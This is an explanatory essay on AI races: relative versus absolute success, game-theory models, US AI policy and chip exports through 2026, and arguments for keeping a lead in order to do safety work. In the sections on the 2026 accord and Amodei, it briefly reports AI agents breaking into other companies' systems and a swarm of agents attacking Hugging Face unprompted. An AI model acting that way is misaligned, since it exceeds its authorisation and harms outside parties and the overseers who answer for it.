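# Winning or avoiding catastrophe: how the definition of success affects AI races

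## Two ways of defining success in a race

In an AI race, companies or governments try to develop more capable AI systems before their rivals do. They can measure their success in two ways. Under a relative criterion, a company or country succeeds to the extent that it is ahead of its competitors. Under an absolute criterion, success depends on the outcome, above all on whether everyone avoids a catastrophe, regardless of who is leading.

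Both criteria appear in real proposals. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation to Congress that year for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement aimed at avoiding catastrophe. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so, but it made no demand about who would be ahead when the ban ended. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) takes this statement as its starting point.

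The two criteria often favour the same action. Better security at a data centre, for example, protects its owner's lead and also keeps dangerous models away from thieves. The criteria give different results for actions that change everyone's risk at once. If the two leading developers each spend an extra six months on testing, the gap between them stays the same, so they achieve nothing by the relative criterion, though by the absolute criterion the testing might be the most useful thing either of them did that year.

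### A lead as an end and as a means

Most people who argue for racing want the lead as a means to something else. As Katzke and Futerman describe the case for an American superintelligence project, its advocates want to stop an adversary from gaining a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate all rivals), and say they don't seek expansion or hegemony. The American advocates of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as "the super", reasoned in much the same way. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes their warning: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Their opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Both camps could want to survive and still disagree about the bomb, because they disagreed about what would happen if the Soviets got it first.

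Katzke and Futerman use a numerical example to show how a government with no desire to win can still race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would put human survival at stake. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. If the US government considers those two outcomes equally bad, it builds superintelligence because a 10% risk is lower than a 20% risk.

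This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the outcomes are "equally bad". If the whole 20% consisted of controlled Chinese dominance, and the government rated this less than half as bad as losing control, the same probabilities would favour holding back. One model of AI races uses the term "enmity" for how bad a rival's safe victory is compared with disaster. The physicist Arthur Compton put enmity about as low as anyone has. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". His position is the purest form of the absolute criterion. Katzke and Futerman, who quote him, call the position extreme and do not base their own argument on it.

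One test of whether a government wants a lead for its own sake or only for protection is whether it would accept a halt if it could be sure its rival was complying. A government that wants only protection should accept, since it would be safe without the lead. The test is hard to apply in practice, because nobody can offer perfect verification and both kinds of government would give the same public reason for refusing an imperfect offer.

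There is some theoretical reason to think that the protective motive is common among states. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states' concern with relative gains changes with the constraints they face, whereas earlier writers had mostly attributed it to states' preferences. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, similarly argues that a state's concern with its relative position is an effect of how secure the state is, and that treating it as a cause is a mistake. If so, a state's wish for a lead should weaken as its surroundings become safer, whereas a pure taste for winning would not.

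### Equilibrium, the trust dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma

How a criterion for success affects behaviour depends on what each side expects the other to do, and game theory is the usual tool for working this out. Its central idea is equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains that such an outcome is stable because each side is already making its best response to the other. Roussel and colleagues illustrate the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Both going to the first shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second. The theory identifies the stable outcomes but doesn't predict which one the friends will reach, and a stable outcome can be bad for everyone.

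Two games recur in writing about arms races and AI. The first is the trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt after a story in Rousseau. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit the others get nothing. Jervis translates the hunters' preferences into arms policy, from best to worst:

1. both sides disarm;
2. one's own side stays armed while the other disarms;
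3. both sides arm;
4. one's own side disarms while the other stays armed.

Both sides most prefer mutual restraint, so neither gains by arming if it can rely on the other to hold back. But each side does better to arm if it expects the other to arm. The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and doubt alone can lead the players to race even though they would all prefer restraint. Jervis gives several sources of doubt. The other hunter may not understand the situation, may be unable to resist a rabbit, or may suspect a third member of the party. Voicing any of these suspicions makes everyone more likely to defect. Even a hunter who has great confidence in his companions may take the rabbit if he will starve after missing one meal.

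The prisoner's dilemma differs only in that the top two preferences are swapped, so each side most prefers to race while the other holds back. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and the only equilibrium is mutual racing, even though both sides would prefer mutual restraint. Reassurance doesn't help, because a player who is certain that the other will hold back can get its preferred outcome by racing.

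Jervis notes that if the players expect to meet again indefinitely, racing is no longer the only rational choice, and the game can be analysed much like a stag hunt. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* adds, however, that once one side can eliminate the other, there is no next round and the players are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. A race for a decisive strategic advantage, if one is attainable, looks like that case.

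Officials have ranked outcomes this way in practice, and Jervis reproduces an example from 1903. W. G. Nicholson, writing for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, compared the possible results of British and Russian railway building towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would spend a lot of money and their relative positions would not change. Nicholson favoured building. Jervis points out that he never mentioned the fourth possibility, that neither side would build. Without comparing that outcome with the others, Nicholson could not tell which of the two games Britain was in.

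### How concern with a rival's gains changes the game

An example with made-up numbers shows how the choice of criterion can turn one game into the other. Two developers each choose to hold back or to race. Each receives 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it receives 3 and its rival receives 0. These might be called physical payoffs, meaning the money, security and chances of survival that each side ends up with. With these payoffs the game is a trust dilemma, because a developer whose rival holds back gets 4 by also holding back and only 3 by racing.

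Suppose each side judges its result partly by comparison with its rival's. Its score is its own payoff minus k times its rival's payoff, where k, the relative-gains weight, is how much the score falls for each unit the rival gains. A side cares only about its own payoff when k = 0, and only about the difference between the two payoffs when k = 1.

| Outcome for one side | k = 0 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
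|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| It races alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Shared catastrophe (−100 each) | −100 | −75 | −50 | 0 |

Mutual restraint scores 4 − 4k, and racing alone scores 3 whatever k is, because the rival receives nothing. Restraint is therefore stable as long as k is at most 0.25. Above that point, each side does better by racing whether its rival is restrained (3 is more than 4 − 4k) or racing (2 − 2k is always more than −3k). Both sides still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing as long as k is below 1, so between 0.25 and 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, even though no physical payoff has changed. Bruns (2018) describes the same kind of transformation in the opposite direction, towards cooperation, where switching the ranking of outcomes turns a prisoner's dilemma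 into a stag hunt, and a further switch produces a game with no conflict.

The threshold of 0.25 depends on the payoffs chosen. If a side gets R from mutual restraint, T from racing alone and S from being left behind, restraint is stable while k is no more than (R − T) / (R − S). A higher payoff from mutual restraint therefore keeps restraint stable under stronger rivalry. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with a game in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their table matches the game described in their text only if the column player's payoff is read first.) With these payoffs, restraint is stable up to k = 0.8.

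The last row of the table is the disturbing one. Any outcome that both sides share equally, good or bad, shrinks by a factor of 1 − k. At k = 0.5 a catastrophe costing each side 100 scores −50, and at k = 1 it scores zero, the same as mutual restraint and the same as any other tie. A purely relative criterion cannot register shared ruin, because a ruin that falls equally on both sides leaves neither ahead. (Above k = 1 the sign flips, and shared catastrophe outranks shared success.)

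Suppose that when one side races alone, there is a 10% chance of that same catastrophe for both sides. The lone racer's score becomes 2.7 − 10(1 − k), and restraint is stable up to about k = 0.81, compared with 0.25 before. The prospect of shared disaster can therefore offset a good deal of rivalry. A larger disaster pushes the threshold closer to 1 but never to 1 itself, because at k = 1 the lone racer scores 2.7 against 0 for mutual restraint, however terrible the catastrophe is.

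Presumably few governments or companies are at k = 1 for human extinction. Still, the arithmetic is a reason to model the prize for winning a race separately from the harm of a disaster, as Roussel and colleagues do in their preprint. They measure the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 and treat loss of control over a superintelligence as a separate public harm, which falls on both the developer and its rival and may exceed the whole value of a safe win. Without that separate harm, they argue, a model could not represent uncontrolled superintelligence as worse than subordination to the other side.

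The example overstates the relative criterion's power because it has only two players. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, studied contests in which "winning is more important than doing well" and found that seeking relative gains does impede cooperation between two actors. The effect is much smaller if the underlying game was not already a prisoner's dilemma, and smaller still with more than two competitors. The example is therefore a better guide to two governments facing each other than to half a dozen companies. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* raises a more basic doubt, arguing that both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and that the main task is to model how states enforce agreements with no authority above them. The two games are useful for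 keeping motives distinct but are a poor basis for forecasts.

### Believing that gains are zero-sum and wanting to be ahead

The weight k describes what an actor wants. People who talk about "winning" an AI race may instead be expressing a zero-sum belief about the world: that one side can gain only what the other loses. This belief can produce a race even between actors who don't care about their relative position.

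Suppose a developer in the example has k = 0 but wrongly thinks that the two sides always have exactly 3 units to divide. It expects 1.5 from mutual restraint, 1.5 from mutual racing, 3 from racing alone and 0 from being left behind, so it will race whatever it thinks its rival will do. A developer with k = 0.5 who knows the true payoffs will also race, because it has a positional preference, meaning that it wants to have more than its rival even if it ends up with less in total. An outside observer would see the same conduct from both, but evidence that mutual restraint actually gives each side 4 would change only the first developer's mind.

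Sometimes the zero-sum belief is correct. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, that any good important enough to fight over can be divided, and that giving one side more of it must leave the other with less. That seems right for territory and for a fixed supply of computer chips. It does not apply to protection from a runaway AI system. If losing control would harm every country, a country cannot make itself safer from that danger by taking safety from its rival. An AI race probably involves both kinds of goods, which is partly why informed people disagree about whether it is positive-sum, meaning that all sides can gain at once.

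People who have argued over which criterion should guide AI development hold five main positions:

- Being ahead is the proper goal of national policy, because the leading country will take most of the economic and military benefits and set the terms for everyone else.
- A responsible developer or a coalition of democracies should stay ahead in order to be safe, since a lead keeps dangerous power out of worse hands and can buy time for safety work.
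- Avoiding catastrophe should come first, whoever leads, and rivals should therefore limit the most dangerous development together.
- Governments have to attend to relative gains whatever they would prefer, because no higher authority will protect a state that falls behind.
- Talk of a race helps to bring one about, a view associated with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter "The most dangerous fiction", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites.

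## Being ahead as the goal of United States AI policy

Being ahead in AI has been the written goal of United States policy since January 2025, but American officials wanted a lead well before that. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that in advanced chips the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. Biden's and Trump's policies differ mostly in the purpose of the lead and in how they treated safety rules that conflicted with it.

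### From safe development to dominance

Biden opened Executive Order 14110, in October 2023, by placing "the highest urgency on governing the development and use of AI safely and responsibly". The order mentioned American leadership in AI later, as something that responsible innovation and competition would make possible. Any developer training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which no publicly known model had then reached, had to tell the government about the training run, the results of safety tests and how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned). In the same week, the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute to test models. But the order gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release, so even this policy could not put safety first when it conflicted with speed.

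A year later, Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI made leadership the first objective, but with conditions. Under it, the United States "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". By that wording, a country that had the most capable systems but did not know how to control them would not have met the goal. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. A companion framework barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

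The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission dropped the conditions the following month. It called for a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence and proposed multi-year government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with the Defense Department's highest priority rating for their supplies. Congress did not set up the programme. In November 2025, Trump described the Energy Department's Genesis Mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but that project is meant to apply AI to scientific research and has no mandate to build general intelligence.

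Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Read literally, this makes dominance a means to three other goals, and a catastrophe would defeat at least two of them.

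In the operative sections of the order, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever was inconsistent with the dominance policy or might "present obstacles to" it. An official reviewing a safety rule therefore had to consider whether it held back the American lead, but the order did not require anyone to consider whether repealing the rule would make an accident more likely. In its fact sheet, the White House (2025) described Biden's order as "onerous and unnecessary government control".

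In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said American technology would remain the gold standard worldwide. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it continued to test models for national-security risks.

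In July 2025 the White House published "Winning the Race", better known by its subtitle, *America's AI Action Plan*. Its introduction describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and promises that winning will bring the same three benefits Trump had listed in January. On the day of its release Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres and another to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. The export order also set a new goal, to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries".

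Trump then turned to state laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. The goal was again global dominance, now "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the White House (2026) followed with a proposed national framework, which Congress had not enacted by July 2026.

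### What counts as being ahead

None of the goal clauses defines dominance. Officials have used at least three measures of it: who has the best models, who has the most computing power, and whose technology the rest of the world uses.

These measures give different results. In January 2026, Trump claimed that the United States was leading China "by a lot". Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, rated the claim half true. Experts and industry leaders put the American lead in models at a few months, while the lead in the quality and quantity of chips was commanding. The third measure, adoption, is less favorable to the United States. The Associated Press (2026), in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, reported that China was seeking wide adoption of cheap open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, and that even American companies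 were increasingly using them.

On the government's *AI Action Plan* web page, officials lean towards the third measure: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". The reasoning comes from earlier technologies. Developers write software for the chips most people own, customers stay with the systems their software runs on, and the supplier ends up deciding how everyone else's systems work. On this view, a slightly better model is worth little if nobody abroad uses it.

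A country that aims for adoption can lose its lead in models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America needed more open-source models to counter China's. An American company that publishes the weights of a strong model may win users around the world, but Chinese developers get the model too.

### Chip exports and the meanings of dominance

The conflict is sharpest over chips, because a chip sold abroad adds to both American market share and someone else's computing power.

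In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for AI Diffusion, a rule to restrict access to computing power. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and the weights of the largest closed models. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to another law firm, Miller & Chevalier. The first tier was exempt from licensing, the second could expect approval, and the third, which included China, could expect refusal. Trump's officials thought the rule would damage the American lead, because it treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class customers and gave them a reason to buy elsewhere. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

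Keeping America ahead was the aim of arguments both for selling chips to China and for restricting its access to them. In April 2025 the government stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier controls, and in July it let them resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Later that month the Action Plan described "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced computing power as a matter of national security.

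In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip, and the Commerce Department set the terms in the Federal Register (2026). For each chip, a company's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to users in the United States. An independent laboratory must test each shipment, and the recipient must screen out unauthorised remote users. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that exporters must also certify that there is enough domestic supply. On the same day, Trump put a 25% duty on such chips made abroad that pass through the United States.

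A made-up example shows how the measures differ. Suppose that in one year American buyers install 100 units of American computing power and Chinese buyers install 20 units of Chinese-made chips. The United States then sells China 50 units, the most a cap of one half would allow.

| | No sales | 50 units sold, on top of Chinese chips | 50 units sold, replacing Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| American computing power for each unit in China | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
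| American-made share of all the chips | 83% | 88% | 100% |

Selling chips to China makes the United States less dominant by the first measure and more dominant by the second, whether or not the exports displace Chinese products. The sales would still reduce the American computing lead, but by less than the example shows, because the real cap applies to each chip separately and American companies mostly buy newer chips that China may not have at all. The effect on each country's models depends on how far a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back, which the table leaves out.

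It is too simple to accuse the government of not wanting to win, because officials may define winning differently from their critics. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. That is a contradiction if winning means having more computing power. An official who measures victory by the world's use of American chips can consistently defend the chip sales these loopholes allow, though he would need to show that they secure lasting customers.

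Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling H200s under licence. It still took $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. The figures so far count against the idea that allowing sales of stronger chips would by itself keep China dependent on them, though they don't show how Chinese buyers would have behaved under a stable American policy.

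Companies also have money at stake in how success is defined. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. Congressional leaders removed the act from that year's defence bill. Members of both parties opposed exporting the chips to China. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the exports before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, as Roll Call reported in *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, is a Republican.

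Export policy tightened in November, after reports that American intelligence officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, of working for China. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to supply China with restricted chips, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies from renting chips they may not buy. Exporters need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. The rule also formally repealed Biden's diffusion framework, which the government had never enforced, and brought back licence requirements for five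 countries that Commerce regards as likely routes for smuggling.

Even then the department kept both goals. CBS News, in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, quotes the department's commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" alongside its promise to protect sensitive technology, and Trump's remark that selling the less advanced chips "is a good thing, not a bad thing". Congress was moving further towards the computing-power view. Eastland reports that by December leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. Together, the bills would restrict chips for China, restrict chipmaking equipment, and require a way to tell where exported chips end up.

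### The case for being ahead

Supporters of the policy start with a military argument. David Sacks, Trump's leading AI adviser, said in 2025 that there was "no question" that the armies of the future would consist of drones and robots run by AI. If that is right, a country that falls well behind in AI will eventually be unable to defend itself, however good its soldiers are. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) says many in Washington see a choice between America keeping its economic and AI advantages and the possibility of a world dominated by communist China, a belief it says Biden and Trump shared.

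The case for being ahead also concerns values, because a country that supplies other countries' AI systems can influence what those systems censor, whom they watch and who can access the data. Vance warned in Paris that governments which take technology from authoritarian regimes chain themselves to a master that will seize their information infrastructure. Some American developers similarly argue that democracies should hold the lead.

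Sacks also argues against trying to end the race by agreement. In September 2026 he said that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that its AI programmes, unlike Soviet missiles, could not be inspected. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, so a promise of mutual restraint would "just hand the whole ball game to China".

His first premise has outside support. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the Chinese government had rejected calls for a slowdown and saw them as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". His premise about verification is also reasonable as of 2026. A government can identify a missile silo in a satellite photograph, but it can't tell from a photograph of a data centre what the computers inside are training.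 Verification could become easier, though. Congress wants chips to report their location in order to stop smuggling, and this would also help arms inspectors, although they would learn nothing from it about chips made in China.

The verification argument applies only to measures whose value depends on what China does, such as a shared limit on the speed of AI development. The United States would gain from guarding model weights, testing systems and reporting accidents even if China did not. Wang's colleague Matt Sheehan calls this "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own sake while continuing to advance the technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a much stronger claim than Sacks when he said that rushing AI regulations into law would mean the United States "will lose the race to China". That would be true only if the rules slowed American developers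 considerably, and being unable to inspect Chinese data centres is not evidence that they would.

In a New York Times interview in May 2025, Vance came close to addressing what a lead would accomplish. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." This is a protective reason for racing. It rates Chinese dominance as a disaster, which is nearly the opposite of Compton's ranking, and it justifies racing only if racing prevents that disaster.

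Katzke and Futerman's example, in which a government accepts a 10% risk of its own to escape a 20% risk from China, assumes that building first removes the Chinese risk entirely. If a Chinese disaster still has probability r after the United States has built its system safely, the total risk from racing is 0.1 + 0.9r, which is below 20% only if r is less than about 11%. Even with these numbers, an American lead would have to cut the danger from China nearly in half before racing made sense. A lead of a few months in models might do that if the first superintelligence gave its owner immediate control over everyone else's projects. Otherwise, the United States would have run its own risk and would still face most of China's.

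### Whether a shared catastrophe counts as losing

A government that counts a shared catastrophe as a loss should be willing to give up some of its lead to avoid one. The written policy since 2025 falls short of that standard, though it does not ignore the dangers. The Action Plan includes government tests of leading models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and research on understanding and controlling AI systems. None of these measures requires the country to slow down, and neither the plan nor Biden's order names a danger at which developers should do so.

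Trump's statements are harsher than the documents. In mid-September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, he dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Taken literally, the slogan excludes a race in which the winner is also a victim. Senator Ted Cruz did allow for disaster, in a way, when he said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots." Like Nicholson's memorandum on the Seistan railways, his quip omits the outcome in which neither side builds them.

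According to Wang, American officials think AI is risky, but when they think about China, "the number one concern is technological competition".

The events of late September fit that description. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the four layers of control to which the one-page text commits them:

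- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

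An executive order issued the same day told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026), the order places no duties on companies, and for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. An American official who speaks of leading the world in super intelligence may therefore be talking about ordinary software.

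The accord is still the closest the Trump administration has come to an absolute goal. It commits each company to preventing certain outcomes, wherever that company stands in the race. All six signatories take on similar duties, so none loses ground to the others by complying, which probably made it easier for rivals to sign together. But Chinese developers have no such duties, so Sacks's objection would have applied to any duties heavy enough to slow the American companies. None of the four layers requires a company to slow down or hold back a model.

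The government has since put some pressure on the companies to keep their promises. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December members of the administration's task force met the signatories and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027, when their board committees also aim to hold a first review. The White House announced no date or condition for stopping a model that fails a review.

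## Staying ahead in order to be safe

Some people want a lead in AI so that the leader can later use it up making the most dangerous systems safe. They argue that when those systems come within reach, a developer or country that is well ahead can stop to do this work, whereas one with a rival close behind can't. They judge success by the absolute criterion and value a lead mainly for the time it provides, though they also expect the leader to set standards and negotiate from a stronger position. Trump's officials, by contrast, have never named a point at which the United States should give up any of its lead.

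### How the argument developed

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the argument its best-known form in June 2024, in a book-length essay called "Situational Awareness". He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him that April, according to Aalborg University, which sets the essay as course reading. *Summary of Situational Awareness* lays out his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

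1. Artificial general intelligence will speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems follow about a year later.
2. Superintelligence will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage by accelerating every branch of science and technology.
3. China is still competitive, and if it gets there first it may be able to establish a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world.
4. Aligning superhuman systems (getting them to do what their developers intend) is a hard technical problem, but researchers can probably solve it with enough resources.
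5. The United States therefore has to get there first. It also has to guard its models and research secrets, because its safety work will matter little if someone steals the models.

A narrow win would not be enough, because alignment takes time. Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of one or two years would give "a reasonable margin to get safety right", and contrasted it with a lead of one or two months. How much margin is reasonable depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on his essay, Dubach concludes that later research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened the case for the essay's optimism about safety.

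Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more political case in a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed, "Who will control the future of AI?" He saw only two possible futures, one in which the United States and its allies shape AI and spread its benefits, and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power. He valued the lead mostly because it would let democracies set the rules.

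Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, added bargaining to this strategy that October in "Machines of Loving Grace". *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) describes a plan in which democracies would secure a lead in AI and then use its benefits to persuade autocracies not to attack them. AI would also help defeat censorship, and the Chinese people themselves would eventually bring about democratic reform.

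By September 2026 Amodei thought it was time to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because studying the weak models of that time to prevent later dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

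Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, he set out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

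He also asked for continued controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model. He told CBS News that he wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". In a separate policy post, Anthropic estimated that cutting off both chip access and distillation might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and argued that this would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

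### A lead of six months and a task of nine

Suppose a country is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Making its next system safe will take nine months, and researchers can only do the work on models that are already close to the dangerous one. The leader stops just short of the danger point and starts the safety work. Six months later the rival catches up, and the leader still has three months of work left.

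The leader must now either build the system with the safety work unfinished, or finish the work and let the rival build first with none of it done. If the risk of disaster starts at 30% and falls steadily to zero over the nine months of safety work, building after six months carries a 10% risk, compared with 30% if the rival goes first. A lead too short to finish the work can therefore still reduce the risk. But if testers would only find the serious fault in the last three months, the first six months of work reduce the risk very little. The comparison also assumes, as Katzke and Futerman's example does, that the leader's system removes the danger from the rival's.

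The time that the leader can actually use depends on more than the headline figure:

| Situation | Months the leader can wait | Months short of nine |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign rival is six months behind | 6 | 3 |
| It is between four and eight months behind, and the leader won't risk losing first place | 4 | 5 |
| A company in the leader's own country is two months behind and won't wait | 2 | 7 |
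| Export controls slow the foreign rival by three months, and all domestic companies wait | 9 | 0 |
| The foreign rival agrees to wait three months, and all domestic companies wait | 9 | 0 |

Amodei wants developers in democracies to coordinate because of the danger from domestic rivals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A company two months ahead of its nearest domestic rival cannot use all of a six-month national lead to slow down unless that rival slows down too. Amodei's range also leaves it unclear whether a nine-month task could be finished before Chinese developers caught up.

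Other estimates of the lead depend on what people count. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which amounted to a lead of about one to two years. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in and how long it would last. A leader that doesn't know the answers will either stop for less time than it safely could or risk misjudging its lead.

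### Whether pursuing a lead speeds up the rival

Amodei acknowledges a drawback of this strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he wrote that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Suppose two developers would both reach the danger point in 24 months. If one pushes hard, it could get there in 15 months, and the other could learn from it and get there in 21. The leader then has six months to spend on safety. But the latest date at which someone builds a dangerous system has moved from month 24 to month 21, so governments have three fewer months to pass laws and prepare defences.

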